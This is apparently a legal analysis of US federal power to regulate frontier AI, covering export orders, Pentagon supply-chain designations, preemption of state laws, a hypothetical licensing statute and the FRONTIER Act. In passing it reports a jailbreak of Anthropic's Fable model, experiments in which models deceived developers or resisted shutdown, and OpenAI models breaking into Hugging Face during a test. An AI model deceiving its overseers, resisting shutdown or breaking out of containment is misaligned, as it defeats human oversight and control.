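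The Trump administration later threatened a more aggressive use of the Act. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that he might use the Act to make it supply its models without its usual usage restrictions. Another part of the Act lets the government require companies to accept defense orders and fill them first. It is much less clear that the government can order a company to sell on terms it offers to nobody. Hegseth chose a different penalty three days later.

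### The FCC, the FTC and state AI laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome. An essay in the Harvard Law Review describes the plan as an attempt to get uniform national rules without legislation, by pressuring courts and agencies. The order directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. It also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to an AI model's truthful outputs.

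A federal agency's rule can override, or preempt, state law only if Congress has given the agency power over the subject. An executive order cannot give the agency that power.

The FCC's main statute, the Communications Act of 1934, covers communication by wire and radio. Section 253 lets the FCC override state rules that prevent companies from providing telecommunications services. The FCC could perhaps use it against a state AI rule that stopped a phone company from running its network. But a developer that trains a model and sells access to it is not providing a telecommunications service, so the FCC could not obviously use section 253 to override a state law requiring the developer to publish a safety plan.

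Two appeals-court decisions on internet service weaken the FCC's position. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit held that the FCC could not bar states from adopting their own net neutrality rules after giving up its main power over broadband. The court reasoned that an agency that lacks power to regulate an area generally cannot preempt state law there. In January 2025, the Sixth Circuit used *Loper Bright* to reject the FCC's net neutrality rules. The court decided for itself that broadband is an "information service", which the FCC cannot regulate like telephone service, and a chatbot resembles telephone service even less than broadband does.

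An FCC standard for AI would also be more vulnerable to the major questions doctrine than Biden's reporting rule. The FCC would be claiming general power over AI models for the first time, under a statute from the age of radio. It would begin regulating software developers, and its decision would displace the laws of many states. Congress had also considered blocking state AI laws and declined to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on those laws from a budget bill, and states would cite that vote as the challengers in *West Virginia* cited failed climate bills.

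Businesses that want fewer AI rules have argued for limits on the FCC. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) urged the Supreme Court to hear a dispute between Sprint and the FCC that does not involve AI. It argued that even when Congress gives an agency discretion, courts must set the limits of that discretion. A state defending its AI law could make the same argument.

The FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Suppose a state requires the developer of a hiring model to adjust it so that older applicants do not get lower scores. The administration could argue that the adjusted scores are less accurate and therefore deceive employers. But the developer can disclose the adjustment, and an employer who knows about it is not deceived. The developer can then comply with both laws, which makes preemption hard to justify. The FTC Act also does not expressly override state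 consumer law, and states have enforced their own bans on deception alongside the FTC for decades.

The policy statement that the order calls for would carry little legal weight. An agency can issue a policy statement without notice and comment because it binds nobody, and for the same reason it cannot displace a state law by itself. Judges would probably also give it little *Skidmore* respect, since it would be new and issued on the President's instruction. *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the President control the FTC's members, but it does not expand the FTC's statutory authority.

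Supporters of stricter regulation worried about these limits two years earlier. When *Loper Bright* came out, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chevron Decision Will Impact Privacy and AI Regulations* warned that the ruling would affect the FTC's plans for rules on commercial surveillance. The FTC now has a different aim, but it still lacks *Chevron* deference.

The executive order's other argument is that differing state laws burden interstate commerce so much that the Constitution forbids them. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that this argument dates from a time when online companies often could not tell which state a user was in. Courts have since reconsidered that assumption.

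### The export order on Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

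The government's reason was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made Fable capable of operating a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities. It said the government already knew about these vulnerabilities and other public models could also find them.

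Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2026) reads the Act as covering technologies with both civilian and military uses, such as commercial AI. Under the Act's regulations, Commerce can notify a single company by letter that it now needs a license to export something. The letter takes effect immediately, with no public comment.

It is less clear that anyone was exporting anything. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Whether Anthropic was releasing technology depends on what the word covers:

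| What the foreign user receives | Is it an export? |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | Probably, but ordinary users never receive them |
| A particular dangerous answer, such as working attack code | Arguably, if the answer is itself controlled technology |
| Access to the running model | Doubtful |

The letter restricted the models as a whole, so it depended on the last of these. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives several reasons to doubt that access is enough. In 2016 Commerce explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Commerce has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the source code.

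Commerce could reply that access lets a foreign laboratory copy the model through distillation, by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this. But distillation looks similar to giving a foreign national the machine-readable version of a program, which the regulations do not treat as an export to that person's country, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from that version.

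Challengers could also cite the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 and which would extend export controls to the use of American technology from abroad. Rozenshtein thinks the House passed the bill because existing law had not traditionally covered such use. A bill that only one chamber has passed is weak evidence of what an earlier statute means. Commerce's own 2016 explanation would help challengers more, because courts would give less weight to a new reading that contradicts it.

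Commerce also cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China. But Commerce's letter covered people from every country, and Commerce did not explain what military-intelligence use it had in mind. If a court applied ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious review, Commerce could lose on that mismatch alone.

A court might not apply it, however, because the 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public comment and judicial review. A challenger can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its powers. Claims that an agency acted entirely outside its powers rarely succeed, and in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) the Supreme Court compared them to a Hail Mary pass. A weak reading of an export statute may therefore be more likely to survive a court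 challenge than an equally weak reading of an environmental statute.

One customer, an American company called Legion LegalTech that had built its product on Fable, sued anyway in Washington on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports the company's claim that the order went beyond the export statute, and The Next Web (2026) reports that the company asked the court to cancel the order. The case shows how far an export rule can reach inside the country, since an American company lost a product because foreigners could use it too. That domestic effect would also make it harder for Commerce to avoid the major questions doctrine by calling the order a matter of foreign affairs.

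The administration could have tried the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute at issue in the tariff case. The Treasury has used it to stop companies from providing some cloud services to Russia. But since 1988 the Act has barred the President from using it to restrict "informational materials", such as books and films. The Harvard Law Review essay on Fable says a model and its answers arguably qualify, and calls the Act an even weaker basis than the export rules.

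### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. An agency therefore cannot shut down such a model by contacting its developer. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating these models.

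Existing export regulations support his conclusion because they do not cover software that is already widely available. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 added some model weights to the control list but, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains, excluded those that developers had released publicly. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

Timing therefore matters a great deal. Suppose an American company plans to publish a model's weights on Friday. A letter from Commerce on Wednesday would cover the release, because the weights would still be secret and posting them online would send them abroad. A letter the following Monday would come too late, because the weights would already be public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

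Even the Wednesday letter would be vulnerable to legal challenge. Because it would keep the model from Americans as well as foreigners, a developer would argue that Congress had never clearly let Commerce control domestic publishing through an export law. The developer would probably also raise a First Amendment claim. In the 1990s, opponents of export controls on encryption software persuaded some courts that computer code is speech. The digital-rights group EFF, which was one of those opponents, thinks restrictions on AI models raise the same concerns.

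Whether a model's weights are speech remains unsettled. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, which are numbers for a machine to process. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers the question open and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections regardless. Mark and Scher also conclude that the major questions doctrine will require new legislation before agencies can license models.

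Foreign open-weight models are even harder to control because their developers don't need an American license. The government could try to restrict their use in the United States under the emergency statute. It tried this with the Chinese-owned app TikTok, but in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020) a federal judge blocked a ban on new downloads, partly because of the statute's exception for informational materials. Congress later passed a law specifically about TikTok, which the Supreme Court upheld in January 2025. That law solved the problem of statutory authority, and a law specifically about open-weight models would probably do the same, though the First Amendment questions would remain.

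### Pre-release testing without a testing law

Under a 2026 executive order, the Trump administration also asks some developers to voluntarily submit powerful models for government review 30 days before release. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the order rests on broad executive discretion and is an attempt to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

A voluntary program needs little statutory authority, since anyone may agree to a test. It is also hard to challenge in court, because a request is not normally a final agency action. But a developer that saw what happened to Fable may not feel free to refuse. If the government can threaten a company with an export letter, a request for early access can work much like a license.

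Secrecy also makes it harder for a developer to sue, because the developer would first need some evidence that it faced a penalty for refusing. Conner notes that it was unclear in October which models the administration's framework covered and who was allowed to see it. A nonprofit watchdog has sued for records of what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

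Relying on informality would still be risky for the government. In the Anthropic case, Hegseth announced in an online post that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Government lawyers argued that the post was not a final action. The California court disagreed, because the head of the department had stated a definite position that took effect at once. The government conceded that no statute authorized the ban. A court could respond the same way to a clear enough threat behind a "voluntary" test.

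### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In late 2025 it demanded the right to use them for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In early March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

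| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Key words | An "adversary" may "sabotage" or "otherwise subvert" a system | Someone may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The California judge, Rita Lin, held that the first statute is about covert acts such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had stated its terms openly, and a supplier does not become an adversary by negotiating stubbornly. The department argued that predicting risks is its special expertise and that the court owed it maximum deference. Lin replied that its argument failed even with that deference, because it had given no concrete reason to expect sabotage. The department had also conceded that Claude was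 no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hidden.

Lin also found procedural faults. The statute required Hegseth to determine that less intrusive measures were not available and to tell Congress which ones he had considered, but he stated the conclusion without discussion. The department's regulations required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but the official who was negotiating with Anthropic wrote it instead. She also held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process, so her decision does not depend only on the statute.

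The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The court also rejected Anthropic's free-speech and due-process claims. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

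The judges disagreed about the meaning of "manipulate". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical account from a technology trade group, quotes the majority as asking "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". On that reading, manipulating a product can mean controlling how it works, so a company can be a risk without any hostile motive. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress was worried about deception by hostile actors. ABC News quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

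The different wording explains part of the split between the two courts. "Adversary" and "subvert" suggest hostility more strongly than "manipulate" does. But the words before "manipulate" in the 2018 Act include "sabotage" and "maliciously", and Henderson's reading fits that list better. The majority's reading would also let the department treat license terms that limit how customers may use a product as a security threat, although many software companies have such terms.

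Both courts interpreted the statutes for themselves, as *Loper Bright* requires, but disagreed about what Congress meant. The D.C. Circuit gave the department more deference on whether the facts amounted to a national security risk. An AI regulator could expect similar deference if it acted on security grounds, but probably less if it set safety rules for ordinary commercial products. The government also has more freedom to choose its own suppliers than to regulate companies that sell to others.

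In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

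## A broadly worded frontier AI statute, tested rule by rule

Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the power to license frontier models, so Congress would have to pass a new law to grant it. The Federal Aviation Administration can regulate AI in aircraft and the Food and Drug Administration can regulate it in medical devices, but neither can control the training or release of a general-purpose model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which President Biden asked to develop AI standards, cannot make anyone follow them.

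Suppose it passed the following one. The statute is invented, but its most important words come from real ones.

- A "frontier model" is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations.
- The agency shall set standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to prevent unreasonable risk to public safety from frontier models.
- Nobody may train or release a frontier model without a license, which the agency shall grant to any developer that meets its standards.
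- The agency may make the rules it needs to carry out the act.

The agency then requires developers to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release. It extends the act to models trained with as few as 3 × 10^25 operations, because newer methods have made smaller models more capable. It also orders developers to stop all training runs of more than 10^27 operations until it decides they are safe.

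The phrase "reasonably necessary or appropriate" comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, and courts have argued about it for almost fifty years.

### The Benzene decision

Benzene is an industrial chemical found in motor fuels and solvents. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Studies had linked the chemical to leukemia, but mostly in workers who had breathed far more than 10 parts per million. At two Ohio plants, seven of 748 workers had died of leukemia, when about 1.4 deaths would have been expected. Most of the seven had worked at a plant where the air had contained well over 100 parts per million.

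OSHA did not try to estimate the danger at 10 parts per million. Its policy was to assume that no amount of a cancer-causing substance was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and then set the lowest limit that companies could achieve without ruining the industry. By its own figures, the new benzene limit would require about $266 million of new equipment and reduce exposure for only 35,000 workers.

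The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the limit 5–4 in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene decision. Justice Stevens, writing for four justices, reasoned that a standard can be reasonably necessary to make a workplace safe only if the workplace is already unsafe. He added that "safe" does not mean free of all risk, since most people do not consider it unsafe to drive a car or breathe city air. Before issuing a permanent standard, OSHA therefore had to find that workers faced a significant risk and that the standard would reduce it.

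The definition Stevens was interpreting does not contain the words "significant risk". He inferred the requirement partly because OSHA's reading would have given the agency "unprecedented power" over American industry, since thousands of workplace substances were known or suspected to cause cancer. Justice Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote because he thought part of the act was unconstitutional. The four dissenters thought Stevens had made the requirement up. But the Court relied on the requirement a year later in a case about cotton dust, and several appeals courts have since treated it as binding.

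A court would very probably read a similar requirement into the invented AI act. The case for doing so is stronger than it was in 1980, because the act's text requires its standards to prevent "unreasonable risk".

### Proving a risk before anyone is harmed

Stevens required OSHA to show that it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million presented a significant risk. The agency can meet this standard without showing that the harm itself will probably happen.

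He also gave the agency some freedom to decide which risks are significant. A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is plainly not significant, but a reasonable person might well think a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing gasoline vapor is. OSHA did not have to calculate exact odds or wait for workers to die, and it could rely on cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

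An AI agency would have a harder task than OSHA, which at least had evidence of deaths at high exposures. If nobody had yet died because of a frontier model, the agency would have to base its finding on indirect evidence. For biological weapons, it could run trials to learn whether a model helps novices and whether users can get around the safeguards. It would also have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed. Developers would probably focus their challenge on these estimates, because they would be much less certain than the trial results and some of the evidence for them might be classified.

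Suppose the agency concludes that one type of model creates a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 Americans. That averages ten deaths a year. In a population of 340 million, each person's annual risk is about one in 34 million, far below Stevens's example of one in a thousand. Yet many people would consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths very serious. Stevens was thinking about workers who breathe the same air every day, so his examples are a poor guide to rare disasters. Congress could avoid this problem by telling the agency to consider both how likely a disaster is and how many people it could kill.

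The risk that a model might escape human control would be harder to quantify. The agency could use expert forecasts and experiments in which models deceived their developers or resisted shutdown. Courts usually defer to agencies on such scientific predictions, but the agency would still have to connect the experiments to a risk outside the laboratory. If it said only that nobody can rule out disaster, its rule would fail as OSHA's policy on carcinogens did, because developers would have to prove that their models are safe before the agency had found a significant risk.

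### Whether the statute itself is constitutional

A developer could also argue that the act's wording is too vague for a valid delegation of power to an agency. A contractor made this argument about the 1970 workplace safety law when it asked for a nationwide block on OSHA's permanent safety standards. It lost 2–1 in the Sixth Circuit in *Allstates Refractory Contractors, LLC v. Julie A. Su* (2023).

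Judge Richard Griffin found enough guidance in the act. OSHA may regulate only workplaces, must find a significant risk, and may not impose standards that are technologically or economically impossible. Congress had also set the penalties itself. Griffin compared the act with other broad delegations that the Supreme Court had upheld, including a power to restrict drugs temporarily when "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety".

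Judge John Nalbandian argued in dissent that the act does not require OSHA to find any particular facts before acting, and does not tell the agency how strict to be. His criticism is fair if one reads only the statute, because the requirement to find a significant risk comes mainly from the Benzene decision. The Court narrowed OSHA's power in that 1980 decision, which made the delegation much easier to defend later.

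The Supreme Court declined to hear *Allstates Refractory Contractors, LLC v. Su* in July 2024. Justice Thomas (2024), dissenting, wrote that the workplace law may be the broadest delegation to an agency in the U.S. Code. He noted that OSHA claimed power over matters as different as the design of lawnmowers and contact between trainers and whales at SeaWorld. Justice Gorsuch also wanted to hear the case. Thomas counted at least five justices who had shown interest in a stricter test, but two of them, Roberts and Kavanaugh, joined the majority that kept the lenient test in *Consumers' Research* the following year.

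The invented AI act would probably survive too. It covers a small number of developers, whereas OSHA regulates almost every business in the country. Its main weakness is that it does not mention cost or feasibility. A court could read those limits into "reasonably necessary", as the Supreme Court did for OSHA.

Even if the government won this argument, a developer could still argue that Congress had never authorized a specific rule the agency issued under the AI act. In *Allstates*, the Sixth Circuit refused to apply the major questions doctrine because the company had attacked the whole delegation and not a particular OSHA standard.

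### What courts have allowed under the Atomic Energy Act

The act's licensing clause resembles the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, in which Congress directed the Atomic Energy Commission to license civilian reactors. The main standards were the "common defense and security" and the health and safety of the public. Congress left the details open because the industry barely existed. McGowan (1968), in *Paul Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission and United States of America*, described the scheme as "virtually unique" in giving an agency so much responsibility with so little guidance on how to use it.

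Paul Siegel lived in Miami, about 25 miles from the site of two planned reactors, and feared an attack from Cuba. He argued that "common defense and security" required the Commission to consider this danger before it approved construction. The Commission refused because it thought private companies could not design reactors to withstand modern weapons. The appeals court agreed that the Commission could leave defense against enemy attacks to the military.

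The case shows how much discretion courts once allowed under general wording, but it would help an AI agency less than the phrase "virtually unique" suggests. The Commission had used its discretion to demand less from the industry, and it had always read the statute that way. An agency that used equally general wording to demand more from AI developers would meet much more resistance in court today.

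An earlier reactor case is closer to the AI act, which requires one license for training and another for release. In 1961 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the Commission did not need as definite a finding of safety before construction as before operation, and could leave the final finding until the reactor was ready to operate. Two dissenters feared that officials would find it hard to refuse a company that had already spent millions.

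An AI agency could rely on this decision if it licensed a training run before anyone knew exactly what the model could do. But an unfinished reactor without fuel cannot melt down, whereas thieves could steal a trained model, or its developer could use it internally, before its release. The agency would therefore have good reason to require strong security before training began and leave most capability tests until later.

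Judges have recently disagreed about how far the Atomic Energy Act extends. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the licensing work, granted a company a 40-year license to store used reactor fuel in West Texas. The Fifth Circuit held that the Commission had no power to license private storage away from a reactor. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3 in 2025 because the challengers had not been parties to the licensing proceeding and so could not sue.

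The Regulatory Review's *A Merits Non-Dodge* (2025) points out that Justice Kavanaugh still spent nearly a third of his majority opinion on the merits and signaled support for the Commission. The three dissenters thought the license was unlawful. Even after seventy years, it was unsettled which activities the agency's general licensing power covered. The invented AI act avoids some of this uncertainty by naming both training and release.

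### The three actions in court

The agency would have very different chances of defending its three actions.

| Action | Words the agency would cite | Main challenge | Likely result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | "Reasonably necessary or appropriate"; license to release | Too little evidence of a significant risk | Upheld | Fairly high |
| Coverage from 3 × 10^25 operations | General power to make rules; "unreasonable risk" | The act's own definition of a frontier model | Struck down | High |
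| Halt to large training runs | License to train; "unreasonable risk" | No clear authorization for a ban | Struck down if open-ended, uncertain if short and narrow | Low |

### Requiring tests before release

The license clause would help the agency most, because it expressly bans release without a license. The agency can hardly decide whether a model meets its safety standards without knowing what the model can do, so tests are a natural part of licensing. The phrase "reasonably necessary or appropriate" also gives the agency some choice over which tests to require.

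Mark and Scher are certain that licensing AI models would raise a major question because of AI's economic and political importance. Since the 2026 tariff decision, that is less certain for an agency doing the job Congress created it to do, and the license clause should be clear enough even if licensing does raise a major question. Mark and Scher accept that Congress does not have to list every policy, as long as the policy clearly falls within the agency's authority.

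A developer would do better to attack the evidence. Some models above 10^26 operations may be no more dangerous than older ones, and the developer would argue that the agency had not found that all of them pose a significant risk. The agency could answer with the Benzene decision, in which Stevens wrote that if OSHA had properly justified a limit of 5 parts per million, it could still have required air monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed to less. The results would have helped OSHA check whether the limit was low enough. Capability tests have much the same purpose, although the agency would still need evidence that at least some models in the covered group are dangerous.

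A pass mark would be harder to defend. Suppose a novice succeeds at a laboratory task 10 percent of the time without AI, and the agency refuses a license to any model that raises that rate above 15 percent. The developer would ask why the agency had not chosen 20 percent, and whether success at this task predicts success at making a weapon. If the agency had no good answers, a court could send the pass mark back for further work while leaving the duty to test in place.

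Licensing also shifts the burden of proof. The agency must justify its standards, but the developer would normally have to show that its model meets them. In *Siegel*, McGowan wrote that Congress expected an applicant to prove that its reactor was secure against the applicant's own "treachery, negligence, or incapacity". Mark and Scher expect courts to treat limits on releasing models as an administrative prior restraint, meaning a licensing scheme for speech. Such a scheme needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and the government must prove that any refusal is justified.

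### Extending coverage below the threshold

To cover models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the agency would cite its duty to prevent unreasonable risk and its general power to make rules.

It would almost certainly lose, because the duty applies only to "frontier models", which Congress defined as models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That definition clearly excludes models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, and a general power to carry out an act does not include the power to change its definitions.

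The Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014). The Clean Air Act required permits for facilities that emitted more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of facility. For greenhouse gases, those thresholds would have covered huge numbers of small sources, so the Environmental Protection Agency used a threshold of 100,000 tons instead. The Court held that the agency could not replace numbers that Congress had written into the statute, even though the change would have reduced the burden on business. Courts would probably be even less sympathetic to an AI agency that changed a statutory number to regulate more companies.

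Congress could prevent this problem with one more clause. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) gives the example of the federal pesticide law, which defines "pest" to include organisms that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency declares to be pests. The AI act could similarly make an express delegation by covering "any other model that the agency finds to pose a comparable risk".

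With that clause, the dispute would be about evidence, much as in the benzene case. OSHA knew that high exposures caused leukemia and assumed that low ones did too. The AI agency would know that models trained with 10^26 operations were dangerous, but it could not simply assume the same of smaller ones. It would need test results from models near the new threshold, or at least a credible curve relating capability to training compute. One of the Court's objections in 1980 was that OSHA had rejected an industry witness's attempt at a similar curve for benzene without producing a better one.

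The agency would probably win if the evidence showed that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations now matched the older frontier models. It would have much more trouble defending a threshold of 10^23, because the rule could then reach universities and small companies that Congress probably did not mean to regulate. A court might treat an extension of that size as a major question even with the additional clause.

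Congress could also define frontier models by reference to a technical standard that an outside body keeps up to date. Van Arsdale and Frazier note that the federal definition of a drug refers to the United States Pharmacopoeia, a privately published list. An agency has less freedom to do this in a regulation because it has to specify which version of a standard it is adopting. Congress would have to avoid letting a private body decide which companies the law covers.

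### Halting a class of training runs

The order to stop training is the most drastic of the three actions and the hardest to predict. The agency would point out that nobody may train a frontier model without a license. It would argue that if no developer can yet show that runs above 10^27 operations are safe, none qualifies for a license, and the order is only advance notice of that.

Developers would answer that a power to license implies that some applicants can qualify. The act says the agency "shall" grant a license to anyone who meets its standards. If the agency has set no standards for these runs, developers have nothing to meet, and the licensing requirement becomes a ban. They would also invoke the major questions doctrine, because stopping the most advanced work in a large industry has obvious economic and political significance and Congress did not mention a moratorium.

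The developers could also draw an argument from the Benzene decision. Stevens noted that Congress had refused to let the Secretary of Labor shut down plants on his own authority, even when workers were in imminent danger. He took this as a sign that Congress did not want to give the Secretary too much power over industry. If Congress had considered a power to halt training and left it out of the AI act, developers would cite the omission as a sign that Congress did not want to give the agency too much power over them.

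In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency used the Toxic Substances Control Act, which covers "unreasonable risk", to ban most products containing asbestos. Although asbestos undoubtedly kills people, an appeals court threw out most of the ban two years later because the agency had not properly considered less drastic measures. Until Congress amended it in 2016, the statute required the agency to choose the least burdensome measure that would work. The invented AI act has no such requirement, but developers would still argue that a ban is not "reasonably necessary" if better security or closer supervision would be enough. The agency would need evidence that neither would be.

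The Nuclear Regulatory Commission offers a better precedent for the AI agency. In 2012, after a court rejected its rule on nuclear waste, the Commission stopped issuing reactor licenses that depended on the rule. It did not resume for about two years, but it let existing reactors keep operating. A similar pause on new training licenses while the AI agency finished its standards would be easier to defend than an order to abandon runs it had already licensed.

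An open-ended halt would probably fail. A 90-day halt, limited to training runs with a specific danger the agency had documented, would have perhaps an even chance. Both predictions are uncertain because no court has ruled on such an order and the justices disagree about how clear Congress has to be. Barrett might accept that a power to license training includes a power to pause it, but Gorsuch probably would not.

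Congress could make the power explicit by letting the agency suspend training for a limited period when this is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". That wording comes from the statute on temporary drug controls that the Supreme Court upheld in *Touby v. United States* (1991), and it would probably satisfy Gorsuch's demand for clear authorization. The agency would still have to show that the hazard was imminent, which might be difficult if the model did not exist yet.

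### How long the rules would take

A lawful rule is of little use if it comes after the models it was meant to govern. Van Arsdale and Frazier report that several agencies' estimates of the time needed to make one rule range from six months to more than four years. The Department of Transportation estimated an average of a year and a half, and the Food and Drug Administration three and a half years. Small changes to a definition may take less time.

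According to Mark and Scher, the White House budget office can take 90 days to review the proposed text of a significant rule. The public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, or as many as 180 for a complex rule. The budget office can take another 90 days to review the final text. With a 60-day comment period, these three stages can last eight months, and the agency also has to write the rule and answer the comments.

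The Paperwork Reduction Act adds delay. An agency needs approval from the budget office before it asks ten or more people the same questions, and a licensing agency would certainly want to send developers a standard form. Mark and Scher put this process at up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268 when the budget office's 60-day review is included. The agency can do some of this work while writing the rule. Mark and Scher are more concerned that the agency might have to repeat the process whenever a change to its safety tests required new questions.

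They conclude that Congress should exempt an AI regulator from parts of all three procedures. The statute could, for example, let the agency issue interim final rules, which can take effect before the agency has considered public comments. It could also set deadlines. A deadline alone does not excuse an agency from taking comments, but a very short one may give it good cause to skip them.

Without help from Congress, the agency would have to rely on the general exception for good cause. Agencies use it often. Mark and Scher cite a 2012 government survey that found about a third of federal rules were issued without advance notice. Courts still interpret the exception narrowly. The D.C. Circuit did accept it for a 2003 rule that let the government take pilots' licenses from people it considered security risks, even though more than a year had passed since the September 11 attacks. But in 2022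 a district judge struck down the federal mask requirement for public transport, partly because the health agency had not justified skipping public comment during the pandemic.

The workplace law contains an emergency power that Congress could copy. OSHA can issue a temporary standard immediately if workers face "grave danger" and the standard is necessary to protect them, but it must replace the standard with a permanent one within six months. This power has not worked especially well. An appeals court suspended OSHA's 1977 emergency limit on benzene two days before it was due to take effect, and in 2022 the Supreme Court blocked another emergency standard, the vaccine-or-testing rule.

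Speed can also weaken a rule in court. After losing its emergency limit, OSHA proposed a permanent one in May 1977 and finished it the following February, fast even for that time. But it had asked the public only whether companies could achieve 1 part per million, not whether 10 parts per million was dangerous. It therefore never made the finding that the Supreme Court later required. An AI agency that cut short its comment period could make the same mistake, because developers and outside researchers would have much of the evidence the agency needed to show a significant risk.

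## The FRONTIER Act of 2026 and the dispute over narrow drafting

The FRONTIER Act, the main House bill on frontier AI, leaves much less to an agency than the invented statute does. It sets the most important numbers and limits in its text and lets a new official in the Department of Commerce fill in selected details. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office calls this rulemaking power "narrow". Supporters think narrow drafting keeps the main choices with Congress and makes the law predictable. Critics think changes in the technology would soon make such a law outdated.

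### The bill and its status

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. The U.S. House of Representatives referred it the same day to its energy and commerce committee and its science committee, and had taken no further action by 9 September.

Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee vote that month. He also wanted to add language on containing AI models, after OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Targeted News Service reports that Trahan released a summary of an updated bill on 19 November and promised to release the full text later.

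The Senate has moved no faster, and Republican senators blocked attempts in September to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. H.R. 9925 will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects Democrats to hold both chambers after that, so Trahan's version may matter more than the July text.

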